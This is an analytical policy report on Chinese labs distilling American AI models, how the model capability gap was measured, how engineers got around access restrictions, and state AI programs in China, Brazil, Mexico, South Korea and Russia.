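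### China's reply and the law

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reported. The embassy had answered earlier accusations by saying that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property very seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Chinese officials were less combative in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they told the US Commerce Department that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

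They are right that the technique is standard, and American officials agree. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) recounts Elon Musk's court testimony that his company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil each other's models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used data from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese lab Moonshot, to start fine-tuning its Inkling model.

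Caixin Global reported that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that called distillation essential and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection. These companies have a stake in the issue too, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains models, and Meta used distillation to train the open-weight model it released a few weeks later.

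Distillation itself is legal. Sokhansanj argues that calling it theft is a mistake under current US law. Copyright does not cover text that an AI system wrote without enough human authorship. Trade-secret law protects information its owner keeps secret, but any customer can see a model's ordinary answers. Distilling a rival's model often breaches its terms of service, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to build competitors. Breach of contract is not normally a crime, but using false identities to get around a ban might break US computer-fraud law.

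Part of this argument may already be out of date. In July, Sokhansanj wrote that the trade-secret case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, Anthropic reported that several labs had obtained some of Claude's hidden reasoning. A court could still reject a trade-secret claim, but it would have to consider that reasoning as well as ordinary answers.

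### Is distillation the main reason Chinese labs kept up?

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the primary factor. None of them published a measurement to support their judgement. The US government was considering sanctions, which gave the official a reason to emphasise distillation, and people close to Chinese developers have an obvious reason to credit the developers' engineers.

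It isn't clear that the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed much. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, says Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gap in capabilities had not changed much. Distillation may instead have kept the gap from growing while American companies bought far more chips. Evidence from after Anthropic tightened access in October is a better test of distillation's effect than earlier evidence.

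Epoch AI's guess about compute savings gives the official's claim some support. In the equation from Mertens and colleagues, a model's score depends on the logarithm of compute. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, it therefore makes up 48 percent of the score lost to a tenfold compute disadvantage. If it cuts the compute to a fifth, it makes up 70 percent. Distillation could then easily be the largest factor. But these figures compare distillation with no distillation. If a lab could get half the benefit by distilling from a downloadable Chinese model, access to American models would contribute much less.

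DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample than it first seemed. Sokhansanj pointed out that it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet made some of China's best models. But according to the September figures, DeepSeek had 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as the February report counted in total. The agencies also accuse it of distilling GPT, Gemini and Grok, which Anthropic's count would have missed. The models DeepSeek finished before July still give Sokhansanj's argument some support, but only if DeepSeek made little use of those other companies' models.

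Lambert's more technical reason for doubting that distillation is crucial is that the best models now depend on *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a model attempts a task many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The model being trained has to generate the attempts itself, because it learns by correcting its own mistakes. Generating the attempts takes up most of the compute. A lab that runs 16 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks must generate all 1.6 million with its own model, however many of Claude's answers it has saved.

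A teacher can still help with the rest of the process. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and in September that Zhipu had used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. A student that has already learned from good examples should also succeed more often at first, so it wastes fewer attempts. Lambert explains why distillation can't replace a lab's own chips and engineers, but doesn't show that its contribution is small, and wrote before the much larger numbers came out.

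The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored 57 on an index of nine tests, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot had developed a new way of connecting the model's layers that matched the standard design with 20 percent less training compute, which is like having 25 percent more chips. The US agencies say Moonshot also trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Both explanations could be true, and K3's score doesn't show how much each contributed.

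Anthropic also concludes that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting answers at scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, since Anthropic's or its cloud providers' chips generate the answers, and fine-tuning on those answers takes little compute. Chip controls do limit the pretraining and reinforcement learning that a student model also needs. Just Security argues nearly the opposite, that distillation lets Chinese labs get around chip controls, but it also concludes that the US should be stricter.

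A lab could settle much of this by training two copies of the same base model with the same methods and compute, one on answers from the best American model and the other on answers from the best downloadable model. Sokhansanj suggests that a US government institute study a similar question, whether open-weight models already provide the same uplift. Until someone runs such an experiment, the most defensible view is that distillation helps Chinese labs substantially in post-training, especially with new skills such as agentic coding, but that nobody has shown it to be the main reason they keep up.

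### Harvesting answers and helping with research

Anthropic's September report also describes Chinese labs using Claude for engineering work. Alibaba used it to build internal infrastructure for developing models and to advance its research on model architecture. SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation project, then launch and monitor the training runs.

Training on a stronger model's answers is different from asking it for help with research. Answers collected for training can be about anything the lab's model should learn, including law, cooking or school maths. When a lab asks for help with research, a single answer may be enough, and an engineer uses it directly. Qiu and colleagues needed 350,000 tokens for an Ascend kernel. By Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange, that is 14 to 35 exchanges, which nobody would notice among millions.

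A rule against training on a model's answers would not stop most of this research help. An engineer who asks Claude why a training run froze, and then fixes it, has not trained anything on Claude's answer. A rule against helping with AI research would not stop harvesting either, because most of the questions that produce useful training data have nothing to do with AI research. A company could reasonably forbid harvesting and allow research help, or worry about both for different reasons. Harvesting gives a rival's model abilities that the leader paid to develop, whereas research help makes the rival's staff more productive.

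Some uses of a model can be described as both "output" and "research help", so a rule would have to mention them explicitly. If Claude grades a student model's answers, for example, its grades become training signals, but it is also doing a job that the lab's staff would otherwise do. The same is true when Claude writes the tasks and tests that a model practises on.

### Anthropic's October defences

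On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers obtained, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also said that the false alarm rate was below 0.1 percent and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. If that rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests could set off a false alarm.

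These figures come from Anthropic, which can only count the extraction it detects. They also concern Claude's protected reasoning, but the ordinary answers that customers pay for are still useful as training data, and so is help with research.

Even a 90 percent cut could leave many exchanges. The totals in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million. If exchanges fell as much as Anthropic says the extraction of reasoning did, between 2 and 19 million would remain over similar periods, compared with the 16 million that it called industrial-scale in February. A lab that finds Claude too difficult to learn from can also switch to another model. Before the October measures, Zhipu tried to learn cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. Anthropic reported that Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best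 model.

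## What followers use, and what changed when access was cut

A follower that loses access to Claude or GPT has to use the next-best model, which by late 2026 was often Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, but Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, The Business Times reported. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came sixth in September on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B is small enough to run on a good personal computer, but Alibaba sells the larger Qwen 4 only as an online service. A lab that prefers a European model can download Mistral's Large 4,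 a trillion-parameter model released in late October, according to The Next Web.

A downloadable model can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 GPUs, spread across eight machines, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. A lab with 500 of these GPUs would have to set aside about 13 percent of them or pay someone else to host the model. The largest followers can also use their own models before release, so their next-best tool may be better than the public rankings suggest.

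### How far behind are these models?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines many test results into one index. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, Tom's Hardware reported. The company had changed its method a few weeks earlier, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. In July, Kimi K3 had scored 57 on an index of nine tests, 3 points behind Claude Fable 5. K3.1 Pro is very unlikely to be ten points worse than its predecessor, so the two gaps can't be on the same scale, and the change from 3 points to 18 doesn't measure how much further Chinese labs fell behind.

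Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the world's best model. For each day, it identified the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as level with an older leader if it wins in as few as 5 percent of simulated re-scorings. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the gap would have been six months.

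Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November with 153.5, so by the stricter rule K2.6 was five months behind at release. The gap then grew daily until a better open model appeared.

The categories of Chinese and open-weight models overlap but are not the same. Epoch AI compared models by country and found that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

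Tests with hidden questions tend to show larger gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind, using nine tests, two of which had questions that developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be partly because labs prepare for public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts that may run them badly.

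The smallest figures come from scores on public tests. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and promotes open-source software, put the performance gap between open and closed models at 3 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence reached the same number on 5 October from LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But DeepSeek fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 percent larger. According to NeuronFeed, Mozilla's report also put Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional tasks graded by experts, which by the usual Elo formula means Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind.

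The gap also depends on the length of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks but seven months on longer simulated attacks. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* describes open models as level with closed ones on coding but behind on complex agentic work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a difficult agentic test, the best open model scored 67.9 percent against 83.4 percent for GPT-5.5. *Prediction*, by the model-hosting company Doubleword, estimated in June that open models were a month or two behind on coding but just under five months behind across 18 measures.

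| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and leading closed models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
| Doubleword | Open and closed models, June 2026 | Just under 5 months overall, 1 to 2 on coding |
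| The Business Times | DeepSeek and Anthropic on LiveBench, October 2026 | 3% of the score |
| Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 18 index points |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity only, but Tom's Hardware also reports it as a general gap.

None of these tests measures help with AI research. The coding and agentic tests are probably the closest, and they suggest that a follower loses little by using an open model to explain an error or write a short function, but loses more by giving it a day's work.

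Even a noticeable difference between assistants may have a small effect on research output. Suppose Claude multiplies a lab's effective labour by 1.7, the rough figure from OpenAI's staff survey, and an open model multiplies it by 1.4, which is a guess. If labour's share of the gain is 25 percent, as MiniMax's budget implied, the lab would produce about 5 percent more research with Claude than with the open model, since (1.7/1.4)^0.25 is about 1.05. This calculation covers only help that acts like extra labour. The choice of assistant could matter much more for Ascend kernels, where GPT-5.2 wrote almost nine times as many working programs as DeepSeek-V3.2.

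### Chinese engineers kept using Claude

Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese companies to use its models, even through foreign subsidiaries, but many do. In July the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. The newspaper also reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lets engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, according to OODAloop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Five ByteDance employees described the scheme. The engineers connect through VPNs, which hide their location. These arrangements break Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law, according to Newspim, a Korean news agency that summarised the report.

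Huang's Wall Street Journal article, *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, likewise reports that Chinese researchers and engineers often use Claude through overseas proxies, with subsidies from their employers. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes a black market in accounts, along with "transfer stations" that buy access abroad and resell it in China. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

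Chinese users of Claude put up with VPNs, middlemen and the risk of a sudden ban when they could use a domestic model with much less trouble, which is evidence of uplift. In Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, a co-founder of a Beijing start-up says he lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the week after the company began asking some customers for photo ID. ByteDance's case is especially telling because it pays for its engineers to use Claude even though it makes a competing coding tool, Trae.

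But paying for a subscription shows only that the expected benefit exceeds a fairly small cost. If an engineer costs an employer $100,000 a year and a subscription costs $2,400, the subscription pays for itself once it makes the engineer 2.4 percent more productive than the free alternative would. The company would make the same decision whether the gain was 3 percent or 50 percent. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told WIRED that Chinese engineers and policymakers have few qualms about using American products, so even a small advantage might attract them.

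Newspim reported that large Chinese AI groups generally avoid transfer stations because the operators might store their prompts or resell them to competitors.

Convenience and habit also explain some of the demand. An engineer who has spent months learning how Claude Code behaves, and has built a project around it, may stay with it after a domestic tool becomes as good. When the employer pays, the engineer has even less reason to switch. Engineers can also be wrong about what makes them faster, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were. Some of the demand comes from Chinese start-ups that also like Claude's coding tools as a source of training data for distillation.

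Popularity can also make Chinese models seem more capable than they are. According to AP, the five most popular models in July on OpenRouter, an American platform that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese. Mozilla's chief technology officer moved much of his daily work to Kimi K3 because it seemed "snappier", and Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, was switching to Chinese models to save money. This doesn't show that Chinese models had overtaken Claude in ability.

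Most users in China are not training large models. The Financial Times and Wall Street Journal reports show that engineers find Claude useful for programming, but not how many of them work on models such as Qwen or Doubao, or how much sooner those models are ready because of Claude.

### Alibaba's ban

In early July Alibaba told employees it would ban Claude Code at work from 10 July, after reports that the tool contained hidden code for identifying users in China. It also told them to delete all Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. A few days later, a Chinese government cybersecurity database advised users to uninstall or update the affected versions.

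Chang (2026) reported in *Beyond Claude Code* that Chinese companies were moving quickly to domestic tools such as Trae and Alibaba's own Qoder. Chang relied mainly on analysts' predictions. Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, predicted that more companies would give up foreign AI tools. The article has no figures on how many engineers had switched or how their work changed.

Alibaba's decision suggests an upper limit on Claude's value, just as ByteDance's payments suggest a lower one. Managers at Alibaba evidently thought the security risk outweighed whatever their engineers would lose by moving to Qoder. The limit is loose, because they may have considered the risk very large. They may also have expected Anthropic to cut them off anyway.

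Alibaba still launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Tom's Hardware thought users liked Qwen 4 less than earlier Qwen models. This is weak evidence that losing Claude Code hurt the model, because a model released four months after the ban was probably well under way before it, and models disappoint for many reasons.

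### Chips and model access tightened together

American companies began cracking down harder on distillation in September, and Anthropic announced its new safeguards in October. The US rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November. A week later, Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One person told Reuters that better defences against distillation were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

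Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. It expects the gap between releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and a person familiar with its operations thought Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. Another person told Reuters that defences against distillation had already slowed Moonshot down, and that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

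The estimate that attracted most attention came from an article in The Information, summarised in SBS News' *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*. One source said people inside DeepSeek estimated that the gap with the best American models could grow from between three and six months to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. This was a forecast, as no complete block had happened. In October, DeepSeek and Moonshot had reportedly made extensive use of answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

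The gap could hardly have reached nine months by early December. If the best Chinese model stops improving, it falls behind by one month every month, as Kimi K2.6 did after its release. A gap of three to six months in early September could have grown to nine only if it was already six months and Chinese models then made no progress for three months. But Z.ai and Alibaba both released new models in November.

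ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a broader estimate. It puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs could not follow American ones at all. Following includes distillation, copying efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, buying the same training tasks more cheaply, reading blog posts and stealing secrets. ChinaTalk's estimate puts all these advantages together at about seven months, and DeepSeek's estimate puts distillation at three to six. Neither gives a separate figure for help with research.

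### What made the gap look wider?

Hardware is the least likely explanation for the November scores, though it may become the most important factor in 2027. A model that scored 47 in late November had almost certainly finished most of its training before the chip rule took effect, and existing suppliers still had most of their 90 days to obtain licences. Tom's Hardware attributes Z.ai's delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source blamed the delay so far partly on defences against distillation and cited the chip rule as a reason for further delay. The older chip shortage could still have contributed, since Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies were already struggling to keep pace when the rule arrived.

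Losing a stronger model's answers fits the timing better. A lab uses those answers late in development, so a shortage in September or October could affect a model due in November. Chinese employees told The Information that it had become almost impossible to get the best American models' full reasoning. Developers also said that American models gave shallower answers to suspicious questions or passed them to a weaker model. The evidence is still only a few anonymous accounts, and developers who are behind schedule have a reason to blame American companies.

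Faster progress by the leaders can widen a gap in points even if nothing changes in China. Tom's Hardware mentions a jump in the abilities of Western models, including the newly released Fable 5.2. The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Bloomberg Intelligence measured its record-low gap soon after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, while the November comparison came soon after an American release. If the gap moves up and down with each launch, comparing only two dates can suggest a trend that doesn't exist.

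Finally, the tests changed. The 3 percent gap in October came from LiveBench, and the 18-point gap in November, or 28 percent of Fable 5.2's score, came from a revised Artificial Analysis index. An analyst would have to run both months' models on one fixed set of tests to find out how much of the difference is real.

### Why the effect of assistance stays hidden

The events of the autumn come close to the comparison that a study of uplift needs, in which some labs suddenly lose a leading assistant and others don't. But labs also lost training data at about the same time and were about to lose chips. An account ban can end both distillation and ordinary help with debugging, so even a precise estimate of its effect would combine the two. The labs didn't lose all assistance either, since engineers could still try VPNs, older models or models from other American companies.

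The effect of the earlier restrictions is unclear. Between May and October, while Anthropic was closing accounts and Alibaba was giving up Claude Code, the gap that Bloomberg Intelligence measured on LiveBench shrank from about 9 percent to 3 percent. That would be surprising if Chinese labs needed Claude's help, except that many engineers still had access and distillation was running at full scale for much of that time.

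A comparison between Alibaba and ByteDance in July and August would be cleaner. Alibaba had banned Claude Code, ByteDance was reportedly still paying for Claude, and the autumn restrictions had not begun. Both companies are also believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A researcher with access to both companies' records could calculate:

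effect of the ban = (Alibaba after − Alibaba before) − (ByteDance after − ByteDance before)

The quantity in brackets could be the number of successful training experiments per engineer each week. Subtracting ByteDance's change removes the effect of anything that affected both companies equally, such as better open models. The result would be wrong if Alibaba's engineers kept using Claude at home, or if either company started a large training run that summer. The result would measure Claude's effect relative to Qoder, Alibaba's next-best tool. Only the companies could supply the records, and neither has much reason to publish them.

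## State programs with few chips

Companies that compete to sell the best model need a lot of compute. A state program may need only a few chips, because a government may only want software for its tax offices or a model that handles the national language well. The program's main problem may instead be a lack of money or of people who know how to use the chips. An assistant can directly supply only the work of skilled people, so its value depends largely on whether the program is short of them.

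### How a government differs from a company

Saving three months is worth less to a ministry than to a company racing its competitors. The company loses customers with every month of delay, while the ministry can often wait for a model that will help teachers plan lessons. But if nobody at the ministry has trained a model before, the project's success could depend on help from an AI assistant.

Secrecy usually makes a commercial assistant less useful. Staff who handle classified data are not supposed to send it to a foreign company, so they need a downloadable model on a closed network, which uses some of the program's own chips. According to *Как России построить "суверенный интеллект"* (2026), on the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru, the Russian government keeps the AI it uses for sensitive work physically isolated from outside networks, and arms, oil and gas companies can't use even downloadable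 Western models without auditing them and rewriting code.

People don't always follow such rules. In its September report, Anthropic described a Chinese municipal cyber police unit that used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A local state security bureau wrote a manual for the rest of the office based on its own use of Claude.

Governments also buy much of their AI from contractors. An assistant can speed up a contractor's programming, but not the tender or the security review. A contractor may be able to use tools that its client can't. Anthropic found that a user, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, had used Claude to draft bids for surveillance platforms.

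How much a language model helps a state program with few chips may depend most on staffing. A ministry with 200 chips and two engineers has as many chips per engineer as a company with 20,000 chips and 200 engineers, so help that works like extra labour could raise the ministry's output by as large a percentage as the company's.

In Mali, one person with a Claude subscription built a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic believes the person was an independent consultant and says Claude did most of the engineering. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform still works because it runs on local models. A state program that needs software built only once may therefore be little affected if it later loses access to the assistant.

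### Beijing's money goes mainly into chips

China's heaviest state support for AI goes to chipmaking, according to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a mid-2025 study by the German think tank MERICS. The state chip fund, which began in 2014, totals 683 billion yuan across its three phases. A national AI investment fund launched in January 2025 started with 60 billion yuan.

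Model developers mostly get indirect state support, such as local vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of a start-up's compute costs. Shenzhen, the most generous city, offers up to 500 million yuan a year across all companies. A voucher for half the bill lets a start-up rent twice as much compute for the same money. If labour and compute are complements, the additional compute makes extra engineering help more valuable.

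But MERICS also reported that as much as 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused, which it blamed on hype among companies and local governments. Some Chinese developers were short of good chips while other chips went unused. An assistant that helps move software to Huawei's chips could bring some of this hardware into use, but not where a data centre is in the wrong place or has no customers. The 80 percent figure is more than a year old, and demand has grown since.

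### What the Chinese army is trying to buy

The best public evidence on a military buyer is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Georgetown research centre that Toner runs. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. An OpenAI model translated the requests, and the researchers read a large subset.

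The PLA wanted software to predict unrest from news and social media, find American ships and submarines, and make deepfakes. In one request, it asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most budgets were small, and contractors often had only three to six months to deliver. The PLA also wants AI to advise commanders, partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. This is also a shortage of skilled people, but filling it would take a finished AI system rather than an assistant that helps engineers write code.

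The hardware requests were modest as well. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Another request was for a server with H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China. A third was for 10 million core-hours on the supercomputer of a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. Most requests were for chips to be installed on the army's own premises.

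The PLA also buys Chinese hardware. Private companies have won most of its contracts for tools that use DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. One of the biggest winners builds its computing systems mainly around Huawei chips. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters also found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, but could not verify every tender Jamestown had seen.

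Projects this small are probably most short of engineers who can quickly turn a general model into a working military system. An assistant could help them a lot, but they already have Chinese models for coding, so an American one may add little. It also can't replace field tests. According to the Jamestown Foundation, experts at a PLA academy warned that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and others complained of small test samples.

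Chips matter more for building models than for using them. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial labs, not the government, build China's best models, and conclude that limiting those labs' compute would also slow the People's Liberation Army (PLA). This seems right for future models, but the PLA can keep using the ones it has.

The requests show what the PLA wants, but not what it got or whether it worked. They also exclude classified documents. The PLA probably keeps its largest AI projects secret, so the small budgets may reflect which projects it publishes more than how much it spends.

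### Brazil, Mexico and the price of a national model

A democracy that wants its own model can publish its plans, which makes the costs easier to study. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimated what Brazil or Mexico would need to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. They consider this good enough for education, legal work and public administration. The training run takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and they calculated the number of chips like this:

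chips = total operations / (training time in seconds × chip's peak speed × 0.552)

The last number means the chips run at 55.2 percent of their peak speed. The table uses this formula for the chips and gives the study's own cost estimates, which cover only hardware and electricity.

| Chip | Training time | Chips needed | Electricity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 90 days | 350 | 893 MWh | $13.9 million |
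| H100 | 150 days | 210 | 893 MWh | $8.4 million |
| A100 | 90 days | 2,240 | 3,271 MWh | $32.6 million |
| A100 | 150 days | 1,340 | 3,271 MWh | $19.7 million |

Letting the run take two more months saves about $5.5 million on H100s, because a slower run needs fewer chips. Electricity costs less than $0.4 million in every case. The 16 H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted would take more than five years to do the same run.

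The cost estimates are probably too low. The study's formula adds 30 percent for other equipment and, in Brazil, a 16 percent import duty. With those additions, the first option would cost $15.0 million in Mexico and $17.4 million in Brazil. The estimates also leave out staff, data, experiments and failed runs. A staff as expensive as MiniMax's would cost more than the chips within a year.

An inexperienced team would also struggle to reach 55 percent of the chips' peak speed. At 20 percent, the 90-day run would need about 965 H100s and cost $41 million before any import duty. If an assistant helped the team reach 30 percent, the run would need about 320 fewer chips, saving $14 million. Skilled help could therefore save Brazil and Mexico money even if they had no trouble buying chips.

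Brazil may now have more trouble getting chips. Malagon and colleagues found that export controls would not be an obstacle, but they wrote before the November 2026 US rule on chips bound for Brazil.

### South Korea's dispute over borrowed parts

South Korea is much more ambitious. In June 2025 it launched a competition to build models about 95 percent as good as the world's best, with government-owned chips for the winners. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said the country was severely short of chips at the time and had few companies trying to build models.

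The government chose five teams and soon dropped one of the strongest, Naver Cloud, for using a vision encoder and its trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into data a language model can process. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* reports that the ministry wanted teams to reset such weights and retrain them, to avoid depending on a foreign licence.

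Naver replied that it had built the rest of the system itself and could replace the encoder at any time. Many researchers thought the rule was too strict because reusing open parts is normal. Lee Kyoung-jun, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thought the real question was whether a licence could limit independent use. Some observers wondered whether an American encoder would have caused as much trouble.

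The rule makes an assistant more useful, because teams have to rebuild things they could otherwise download. The ministry objected to foreign weights, so a team could presumably still ask Claude to debug its training code. Such help leaves no foreign weights in the finished model, though the team depends on a foreign company while building it.

South Korea's government sped up plans for its own cybersecurity model because it feared losing access to foreign models, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026). It also decided that the leaders in AI were pulling further ahead, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April 2026. It now plans a separate frontier AI program worth 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). Of that, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would go toward training data, according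 to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Participating companies must match the government's investment.

Spending 83 percent of the money on chips suggests that officials see compute as the main shortage, but it isn't proof, because the companies' matching money could pay for staff. Critics also question the two programs. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same data, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Both teams can use an assistant to clean data, but officials still have to decide which program should exist.

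### Russia is short of everything

Russia lacks chips, money and people. Its best-known computing clusters predate the large sanctions of 2022 and mainly use Nvidia's old A100 and V100 chips, according to *消失的大国* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng. Sberbank, the state-run bank that makes the GigaChat model, hopes to buy Chinese chips instead but will have to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, Reuters reported in *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026). Russia's own chipmakers aim to reach a 65-nanometre process by 2030, about 25 years behind the leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.

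Many specialists left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russian AI companies raised only about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. The state has set aside 70 billion roubles (about $0.9 billion at early-2026 exchange rates) for AI in a national project that runs from 2025 to 2030. That is roughly a quarter of South Korea's new program. UNIAN's *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ* quotes Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor, as saying that a serious competitor to the leading models would cost several billion dollars or even tens of billions, which Russian companies don't have. It also reports that Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Sberbank and its rival Yandex this autumn.

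Many Russian developers avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from a Chinese model. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. Adapting Qwen takes few chips, and a capable assistant could do much of the work of an engineer who has emigrated. Russian companies already get ChatGPT subscriptions through middlemen, Hindustan Times reported, though they can also run Chinese models in Russia.

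Russia's own rules could make it harder for its developers to manage with few chips. Stricter definitions of a "sovereign" model take effect in March 2027, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad*. An early draft of the law would have allowed only training data of Russian origin, but the government softened it after large companies objected. If the final rules exclude models built on Qwen, developers will need far more compute, and help from a language model can't supply it.

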